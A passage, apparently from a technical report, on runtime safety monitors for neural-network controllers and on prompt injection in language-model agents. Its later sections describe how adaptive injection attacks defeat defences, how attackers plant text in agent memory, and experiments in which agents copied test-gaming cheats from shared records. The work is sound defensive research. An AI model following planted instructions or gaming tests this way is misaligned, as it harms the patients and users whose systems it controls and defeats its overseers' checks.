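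Segregation can prevent complex software from delaying the safe controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safe controller run correctly in every control cycle. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or make it late, which amounts to spatial and temporal independence.

Segregation does not solve the problem of the slippery floor. If the maker assumed the worst floor from the start, the cart would brake more often than it needs to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues instead recalculate the safe region to suit the conditions while the machine runs (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha add a second monitor that can trigger the switch when the machine no longer behaves as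 its model predicts (*RSimplex*, 2018).

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems on a hypervisor called CLARE, which divides one chip into two partitions. The first system balances a rod upright on a motorised arm, and the second drives a small rover along a corridor.

| | Safe partition | Partition with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Erika3, a small real-time operating system, with the sensors, motor control, safe controller and monitor; one core | Linux and the neural network; three cores |
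| Rover | Reduced Linux without internet access, with the laser scanner, motor control, safe controller and monitor; two cores | Standard Linux with internet access, the camera and the neural network; the remaining cores |

In both systems, the network's partition has no direct access to the motors. It receives sensor values and returns a command. On the rover, these travel through two memory buffers, each writable by only one side. In *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*, Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies of car software and found similar one-way, read-only containers.

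The pendulum's state consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers approximated the recoverable region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in these four dimensions. The matrix P describes the ellipsoid's shape, and for a state x, the value xᵀPx is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The safe controller takes over when this value reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. This gap keeps the system from switching rapidly between controllers.

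When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance.

The network's answer had to arrive within the 4-millisecond control period. In 10,000 measurements, the full exchange between the partitions took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds, so the slowest finished 0.024 milliseconds before the deadline. A late answer would not necessarily topple the rod, because the monitor also checks that the network's messages are fresh. The measured steps inside the safe partition each took less than 4 microseconds.

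However, the pendulum's monitor skips the third Simplex step. It checks where the pendulum is but doesn't predict where the next command could take it. The researchers acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires this prediction, so the prototype works but lacks the full guarantee that Simplex can offer. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were tight, their ellipsoid is a cautious estimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

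The rover's monitor uses distances from the laser scanner. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The rover avoided a wall when the researchers drove it at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

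They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover still completed the course, with the monitor reducing its speed near the walls. They concede that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. They changed values in the permitted channel but did not try to break out of the network's partition, so the test covered the speed limits but not the hypervisor's isolation.

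The safety argument is weak at the side walls. The researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly on the grounds that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. But that limit is in the untrusted partition, and the simulated attack removed it. Although the rover hit nothing in that run, a safety argument should not depend on a limit that an attacker can change.

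Both networks were small and ran on the main processor. The pendulum's network had 769 parameters, while a language model has billions and would probably need an accelerator, which would bring contention and memory-access problems. The rover's safe partition also ran Linux and a large robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, so the rover's safety depends on much more software working correctly than the pendulum's does.

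### Control cycles in a robot arm

*Jiao* divides a robot's computer into three partitions using the Jailhouse hypervisor. One runs Linux, perception and user applications, and another controls the joints. The third, the Safe IO Cell, operates the circuits for the motors, brakes and emergency stop. It checks for regular signals from the other software, compares commands with preset limits, and can stop the robot independently of the other partitions.

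Installers of such robots often change settings afterwards, even critical ones such as force limits. In *Jiao*, a service checks each new setting against declared bounds before the control partition applies it. If the check fails, the controller keeps its last good settings.

The researchers measured how regularly a robot arm's control cycle ran with perception software on the same computer. The cycle should take one millisecond.

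| Deviation from the normal cycle length | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Limit that 99% of cycles stayed within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Share of cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

Partitioning made the cycle much more regular, which helps several joints move together. But the arm missed no cycles with or without partitions, so the experiment doesn't show that partitioning prevented a failure.

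The results come from 10-minute recordings of one type of workload. *Jiao* leaves systematic fault injection to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how reliably the Safe IO Cell stops the motors. A maker who wanted to copy the design would also have to consider that nobody has changed Jailhouse's code since January 2023, as Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) report in *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors*. Moving to another hypervisor would mean measuring the timing again.

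### Cars and insulin pumps

Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, uses a neural network to help steer ordinary cars. A separate microcontroller, the panda, relays openpilot's commands to the car. The panda blocks them unless the driver has switched on cruise control, and pressing the brake cancels that permission immediately. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, none of the system's functional safety depends on the network.

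The panda also limits how sharply the system can steer. Under the standards that comma.ai cites on its *Safety* page, maximum steering takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways, which should give an attentive driver time to react. The driver is effectively the safe controller. The system can safely do nothing only because the driver is always supposed to be ready to take over. The company says it observes ISO 26262 guidelines but offers no warranty of fitness for any purpose, so openpilot is an example of a product in use, not a certified one. Its separate microcontroller makes it closer to the two-computer pump than to the one-chip pump.

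NVIDIA describes a similar division in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a conventional safety system runs in parallel with a neural network that does the main driving. Its announcement gives no measurements of how well the two are isolated.

A closer comparison is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) category for infusion pumps that accept commands from a separate dosing program. The FDA's rule, *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), requires such a pump to keep operating safely when it receives values outside the specified bounds. If the connection fails, the pump must maintain safe therapy, for instance by returning to a pre-programmed rate. It must also record the commands it receives, so that investigators can trace a dosing error to its source.

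The dosing program can be part of the pump's own firmware, as it is in Medtronic's SmartGuard, according to the FDA clearance document republished by Innolitics. The pump sends the program glucose readings, and the program sends back commands that adjust the insulin every five minutes. The document describes the method as adaptive control and does not mention a neural network.

The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes one such system, AIDANET, which six adults with diabetes each used for a week. Its neural network imitates an earlier dosing algorithm. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of what that algorithm would have given. The comparison measured the network's accuracy, but not its separation from the pump's other software.

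### What a range check misses

In all these systems, the network sends one number or a short list of them, which ordinary code can compare with a limit. The check stops extreme values but not wrong values within the limit. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a network that detects meals and doses insulin for them. About one in six of the meals it detected had not taken place. A dose for a meal that never happened can be well within the pump's limits and still push a patient's blood sugar too low.

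Existing safety filters for autonomous driving have the same problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that they mainly check for collisions and similar dangers. A command can pass those checks and still prevent the car from completing its route.

In the infusion pump, the patient with failing kidneys could receive 24 milligrams over six hours instead of 6 milligrams, even with every individual command in range. The checker would catch more such errors if it also limited the total dose over several hours, provided the limit suited the patient. It could also reject sudden increases, but some patients need them.

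Sha also gives the example of a painkiller pump with a button that the patient can press for more of the drug. Nobody can verify how a patient in pain will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. The maker could likewise treat the dose proposer as a source of requests that may all be wrong.

A full Simplex design for the pump would need to define a recoverable region for the patient. Stopping the motor does not remove the drug already in the blood, just as braking doesn't stop the cart at once. The checker would therefore have to stop the infusion before the drug reached a dangerous level, using a model of how quickly this patient absorbs and clears it. How soon the drug returned to a safe level would also matter. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup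 controller designs for setting no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

Free text is much harder to bound. Suppose the proposer writes, "Start at 2 milligrams and double the rate if the pain continues." Both 2 and 4 are below the limit, but the instruction doesn't specify how often to double. A program that turned such sentences into pump settings would become part of the safety function. A fixed menu of options, such as "keep the rate", "lower it" or "call a doctor", would be easy to check, though any of them could be the wrong choice.

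The maker could show the text only to a nurse and send only the number to the checker. The text could not then affect the motor directly, but it could still influence the nurse. FDA guidance on automated medical devices, as summarised by the regulatory consultancy RegDesk, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust information from automation without verifying it. If the nurse's confirmation protects the patient with failing kidneys, a persuasive but mistaken explanation weakens that protection. The screen could help by showing the proposed rate next to kidney results taken directly from the laboratory system, not from the proposer's summary.

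### How far the tests reach

These and other projects are good evidence that Simplex is practical with a neural network. Jäger and colleagues tested their version on a physical robot, and it kept the robot safe when they injected faults. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an aircraft demonstration in which a monitor compared a neural network's avoidance plan with a backup plan. The scenarios included a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective.

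Each test covers one configuration and the faults its designers thought of, and often runs only briefly. Ten thousand pendulum cycles amount to 40 seconds of operation. Even if none is late, the true rate could still be about 270 late answers an hour. The pendulum's fallback can handle a late answer, but a maker could not use this result to show that a safety function always meets its deadline.

Networks can also have faults that no designer would think to inject. Cofer reports that a mathematical analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. A monitor can make up for such an error only if it detects the danger in time and has a safe alternative.

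The monitor and the network may also fail from a common cause. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, since copies of a learned component tend to make the same mistakes. Nesti and colleagues used different algorithms, but the rover's network and monitor rely on the same laser scanner. If the scanner failed to detect a glass door, the network could drive the rover towards it and the monitor would not intervene. This concern is greater when the monitor is itself a trained model.

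Engineers can search for such failure paths systematically. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies the hazard-analysis method of that name to a neural-network autopilot for formation flight, to determine which safety limits its monitor must enforce. A hazard analysis of the infusion pump should include dangers that would remain even if the proposer and the checker both worked as designed, such as kidney results that belong to another patient or are two days old.

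## Experiments on untrusted text in a shared context window

A Simplex monitor is practical because the neural network can send it only a few numbers. The one-window pump has no such restriction, because one model reads the limit, the checking instruction and the clinical notes together. Developers have tried to keep trusted and untrusted text apart inside the window by marking the text, ranking its sources and training the model. Researchers have measured how often each method fails.

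### Why the window has no boundary

To choose its next token, a language model combines information from the tokens before it. In the standard design, attention, the model gives each earlier token i a relevance score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

It then mixes the information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. Because e^s is positive for any score, every token the model attends to has some influence on the result. If a toy window contains one token from the pump's limit, which scores 4, and one from a clinical note, which scores 0, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. But the scores depend on the text, so whoever writes the note can change them. If the note's token scored 6, its weight would be 0.88.

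Designers can hide one passage from another completely by forcing the attention weight between them to zero. That would give the pump a real boundary, but the proposer is useless if it can't see the clinical notes. It has to use the notes without obeying any instructions in them, and the attention formula has no setting for that.

Chat models receive role labels, which are reserved tokens that mark where the developer's instructions, the user's request and a tool's output begin. The surrounding software can stop outsiders from inserting these tokens, but the model still processes them as part of the same sequence as the other text, and it has learned how to continue after each one from training examples. A role label therefore works only as well as the training, whereas a memory management unit blocks a forbidden write whatever the program does.

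In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into ordinary web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. The same fix isn't possible in a language model, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

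The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. A year later, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the injected instructions reach the model through an email, web page or file. Real products have also been vulnerable, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had a flaw called EchoLeak.

### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to measure indirect prompt injection under realistic conditions. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, while text planted in the data pursues one of 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

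40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

Ordinary code then checks the outcome, such as whether money left the account. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might influence it too. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings.

In 2024, one generic attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, then a leading model, when the attacker knew the names of the model and the user. A wrong guess at either name roughly halved the rate. The success rate depended even more on the setting, reaching 92% in the team chat, where attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. The attack never achieved one travel goal, apparently because it required two unrelated harmful actions and the agent often carried out only one.

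Attacks that missed their goal also did damage. For most models, the share of the user's own tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points when the data contained an attack. In the pump, a failed attack could still result in a poor dose proposal for the patient.

The most effective defence in these tests was a tool filter, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The agent selects the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, and ordinary software then blocks all others. An agent that selected only a tool for reading emails can't send one, whatever the emails contain. The filter works outside the context window, so it does not depend on the model distinguishing instructions from data.

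It cannot help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. The pump belongs in this group because the agent's job is to set the rate, and an attacker needs only a wrong rate to harm the patient.

AgentDojo's attacks always add something unwanted to the task, but real documents also contain instructions that the agent should follow. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties. A clinical note, for example, may legitimately include an instruction to halve a pump's rate overnight. A pump that ignored every instruction in the notes would resist injection but still harm patients, so its model has to classify instructions as legitimate or not using only the text.

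### Markers, ranks and training

The easiest defences to implement change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts delimiters around untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Other defences change the weights. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, which trains the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool. StruQ trains a model to take instructions from one part of its input and treat the rest as data. Meta SecAlign uses preference training. Its training data pair each poisoned input with one answer that keeps to the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

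Most of these defences performed very well when their developers tested them on fixed sets of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences, ten of which concern prompt injection, with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people.

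| Defence | How it should work | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% of cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
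| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a simple dummy task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompting defences and those that worked without them. Against the trained defences, most automated attempts were written to look like higher-ranked text. This is consistent with the architecture, because a model that has to infer rank from text can get it wrong.

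On a subset of scenarios, automated search attacks succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers had ample computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see a confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants text in one hospital's records would get no such feedback, but if the pump uses a commercial model, that person can practise on the same model elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks.

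### Rates for current models

Newer models resist injection much better than GPT-4o did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American AI institutes helped to design or run. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

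In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent could misfile a message about an urgent deadline and then give the user a normal-looking inbox summary. A nurse who has to confirm each rate could be misled in the same way.

The participants knew the conversation so far and the exact action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, well above what attackers would achieve in practice. Participants could experiment freely before submitting an attack for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

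Developers now publish prompt-injection success rates in system cards, their reports on tests of new models. Two technology news sites, The Decoder and VentureBeat, and the company Digital Applied (2026) have reported results for Anthropic's Claude models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (July 2026) reports the best single result, with no successful attack on that model's browser agent in 129 scenarios.

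| Model | Test | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% at the first attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen interface | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
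| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% per attempt (2.09% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Attack success rates trend downward, but the rows are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack and the later Opus 4.8 did not, which probably reflects differences in the attacks more than in the models. The Opus 4.6 results also show that performance in one setting predicts little about performance in another. A maker who saw only its coding result might have trusted the model with a screen interface, where nearly one in five first attempts succeeded.

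OpenAI tested the instruction hierarchy separately against two kinds of attack. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, failed in about 0.05% of attacks in which users directly tried to override higher-ranking instructions. It failed in 3.77% of attacks hidden in material it had to read for its task, roughly 75 times as often. The pump's problem is of this second kind. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two sets of attacks were different.

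Retries also raise the success rate against Opus 4.5, from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The average therefore combines scenarios where an attack soon succeeds with scenarios where a hundred attempts fail, and a pump's maker would need to know which kind applies to the pump.

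### What zero successes can show

Suppose a new model resists all 629 of the original AgentDojo cases. If each case is an independent trial in which the attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^629. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.00475.

With 95% confidence, the tester can conclude only that the true rate is below about 0.5%, or 1 in 210. The same calculation for the 129 browser scenarios that Opus 5 withstood gives an upper limit of 2.3% of scenarios.

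Whether 0.5% is good enough depends on how often the function has to work. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, allows a function that acts at most once a year to fail dangerously in up to 1 in 10 demands. Twenty-nine trials without a failure would support a claim that the function meets that limit. But the pump's agent reads notes all day, so the SIL 1 hourly limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures applies. If the agent read one note an hour and every note contained an attack, an attack success rate of 0.475% would be 475 times the limit. Supporting a claim that the agent meets the hourly limit would take about 300,000 trials without a successful attack.

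The share of notes that contain attacks depends on attackers rather than on the pump, because an attacker who finds a text that works can put it in as many notes as he can reach. The maker therefore couldn't rely on attacks being rare to claim SIL 1, even though the rate would be within SIL 1, at 4.75 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, if only 1 in 1,000 notes contained an attack.

The 629 cases aren't independent. They combine only 27 attacker goals with 97 tasks, and a model that resists a goal during one task will probably resist it during another. In the worst case, all the cases with the same goal succeed or fail together, which leaves 27 trials and an upper limit of 10.5%. That is above even the SIL 1 limit for functions that act once a year.

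More trials would solve both of these problems, but not the problem of sampling. The formula holds if the attacks during real use are like a random draw from the tester's collection. Accidental faults come reasonably close to this, but adaptive attacks do not, because the attacker discards failed attempts and keeps searching.

Results for Meta SecAlign show the size of the error. If its 2% attack success rate on fixed attacks had come from 13 successes in 629 trials, the usual method would have put the true rate below about 3.3% with 95% confidence. Nasr and colleagues then reached 96% with adaptive attacks. The 3.3% bound would have applied only to the fixed attacks.

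Even a truly low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when attempts take little effort. At 0.475%, an attacker needs about 210 tries on average to succeed once, and the competition's participants made well over a thousand times as many. After one success, the attacker can reuse the same text, and its success rate may be close to 100%.

### Whether training can make the risk acceptable

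David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Detectors, markers and training are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into misusing them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable.

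He therefore advises limiting what a confused model can do. Ordinary code should restrict the model's actions, and the model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An agent that reads emails from strangers should have only the tools one would give a stranger. Marking untrusted text is still worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, and logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still practising. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

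OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. People who put more faith in training usually argue only that it can lower the attack success rate enough to make the risk acceptable, especially when several defences are used together. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that Opus 5's training, combined with injection detectors and Claude Code's automatic permission checks, brings the success rate down to "~0".

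This position is stronger now than when Nasr and colleagues published their results. They noted that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks had never helped much, but generating new attacks inside the training loop had given meaningful robustness. OpenAI has since used self-play to train an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which makes this kind of training possible at scale. Several of the 2026 figures also come from adaptive attackers, so they are better evidence than the near-zero attack success rates that did not hold up in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 followed a month later.

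The two sides disagree less about assistants with modest powers. If the worst outcome is a misfiled email, a 2% success rate after 15 attempts may well be tolerable, and David C's advice leaves room for that. The dispute matters for functions where one successful attack could kill someone. The maker would then be relying on a low measured rate instead of a mechanism that prevents the failure, and that rate covers only the attackers, settings and model version tested. The architecture gives no assurance that the next attacker won't do better. The maker would struggle to write the rationale IEC 62304 requires from such evidence, and would need to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

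A model can also score well on safety while failing to do its task. The security company Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores in its attack tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained why it was refusing. The pump can respond to an empty response by holding the last approved rate or calling a nurse. But then anyone who can add text to the notes may be able to interrupt the patient's pain relief, and the maker has to include that in the risk analysis.

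### Contamination without an attacker

Text can spread harm through a context window even if nobody intends it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents solved programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade them to cheat by tailoring the code to the faulty test.

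When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions and whether each was accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, and differed only in the other text in their context windows.

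Several of the experiments tested, in effect, whether a marker can neutralise a piece of text:

- When the record added that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat, down from 96%.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.
- A header stating that the record was for information only reduced cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 80%.

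These labels often failed even though they were accurate and no attacker was trying to defeat them, perhaps because a rejected cheat shows the agent a method that passes the test. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe that recognises statements that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. Both values are clearly above zero, but their margins of error overlap, so the effect of the label is uncertain here.

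Warnings worked better when they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also passed between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six others. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem in the same networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

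Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the same calculation as before, its true cheating rate could still be as high as 3.5%. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A pump maker can't use these results to estimate how often something similar would happen with doses.

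The experiments do suggest what to look for. Suppose several dose proposers in a hospital can read a shared log of past rates, and the limit checker has marked 4 milligrams as accepted for the patient with failing kidneys. The mark means only that 4 is below the limit of 5. Another proposer might treat it as evidence that the dose suited a patient with failing kidneys, and suggest the same dose for the next such patient.

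### Poisoned memory stores

A shared log of this kind is a memory store, and text saved there can lose the record of where it came from. When an agent reads a clinical note, the surrounding software can mark the note as untrusted. If the agent then summarises the note and saves the summary, a later session loads the summary as the agent's own record, usually without the marker.

Second, an attacker who gains access once can plant an entry that many later sessions load. Suppose the entry has a 0.5% chance of changing the agent's behaviour each time a session loads it, independently of the other times. Over 200 sessions, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The entry may also take effect in a session that has more powerful tools than the session that saved it. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that their tool filter could fail in much the same way if text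 from one task stays in the context during later tasks.

An agent's own writing can also contaminate the store. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection since 2022, describes an OpenAI report on the summaries that agents write when their context window fills up. During training, some of OpenAI's models wrote what amounted to prompt injections for themselves into these summaries. An origin label would not have caught this, because the text did come from the agent.

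In one of Vaid's experiments, starting a new session with short notes removed most of the contamination from the earlier conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap nearly closed, at 39% against 32%. However, nobody had written those notes to mislead, and an attacker would choose text likely to survive a summary.

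For the pump, the safest memory store holds no free text. Ordinary code could save the drug, the rate, the time and the name of the nurse who confirmed it, and reject everything else. This would keep planted sentences out of the store, though a wrong rate could still get in. If the agent needs free-text notes, the software around the model has to label each note with its source and apply that label to anything the model derives from it, as designs such as CaMeL and FIDES do. The software then uses the label to restrict what the agent may do with the text, even if the model ignores the label.

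## Information-flow control for language-model agents

Even if outside text sometimes fools the model, a designer can limit the damage with information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that the rules for that source don't allow. Ordinary software does the tracking and blocking, so the limits don't depend on the model's judgement. However, the software also blocks some harmless tasks.

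### Labels and how they combine

Most access controls of the 1970s restricted who could open a file, but not where its contents could go afterwards. A program with permission to read a secret file could copy it into a public one. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) proposed labelling every file, variable and user, and checking each movement of data against the labels.

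Agents need labels for both trust and secrecy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the simplest scheme, in which data are either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Trusted data may flow into untrusted places, and public data into secret ones, but not the other way round.

When a program combines data labelled A and B, the result also needs a label, which Denning writes as A ⊕ B. This must be the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both A and B, so trusted ⊕ untrusted is untrusted. A finite set of labels is a lattice if it has a lowest member and every pair of labels has such a combination.

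Labels can also be lists of people, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. If a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist may read one clinical note, and the doctor, the pharmacist and a billing clerk may read another, then only the doctor and the pharmacist may read a summary of both. For trust, the label lists everyone who could have written the data. The summary's list combines the lists from both notes, because anyone who wrote in either note may have influenced the summary.

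Denning showed that if each operation respects the labels, any sequence of operations does too, so the software can check one step at a time.

Information-flow tracking can't separate the influence of different inputs inside a language model, because every token in the context window can influence every output token. The safe rule is to give the output the combined label of everything in the window. If the window contains even one letter from outside the hospital, everything the model then writes is labelled untrusted.

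### Explicit and implicit flows

Copying a value or computing with it causes an explicit flow. An implicit flow passes through a condition, as in Denning's example:

if a = 0 then b := 0.

Suppose b starts at 1 and a program sets it to 0 only if a is 0. The final value of b shows whether a was 0, even when the program skips the assignment. Software that updates labels only when an assignment runs will miss the flow of information in that case.

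Denning describes a remedy by Fenton, whose machine keeps a label for the current point in the program. When the program enters a branch that depends on a, the machine combines a's label with this one and checks every write in the branch against the result. Fenton proved that this is enough when each variable has a fixed label. If labels change with the contents, as they do in most agents, the software may also have to raise b's label when the program skips the assignment to b.

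An agent's most important conditions are its own decisions. If an agent reads a note and then decides whether to call a doctor, the note has influenced the call, even if the call contains none of the note's words.

### Two context windows

Apart from small numerical effects of shared hardware, each call to a model depends only on the model's fixed weights and the text in that call's context window. Two calls with separate windows can't influence each other through text unless the surrounding software copies text from one to the other. That software can therefore enforce a boundary between them, which nothing could do inside a single window. The boundary holds even if both calls use the same weights, although they would then have the same blind spots.

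Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, based a design on this separation. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and tells the model only the name.
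2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks to display VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

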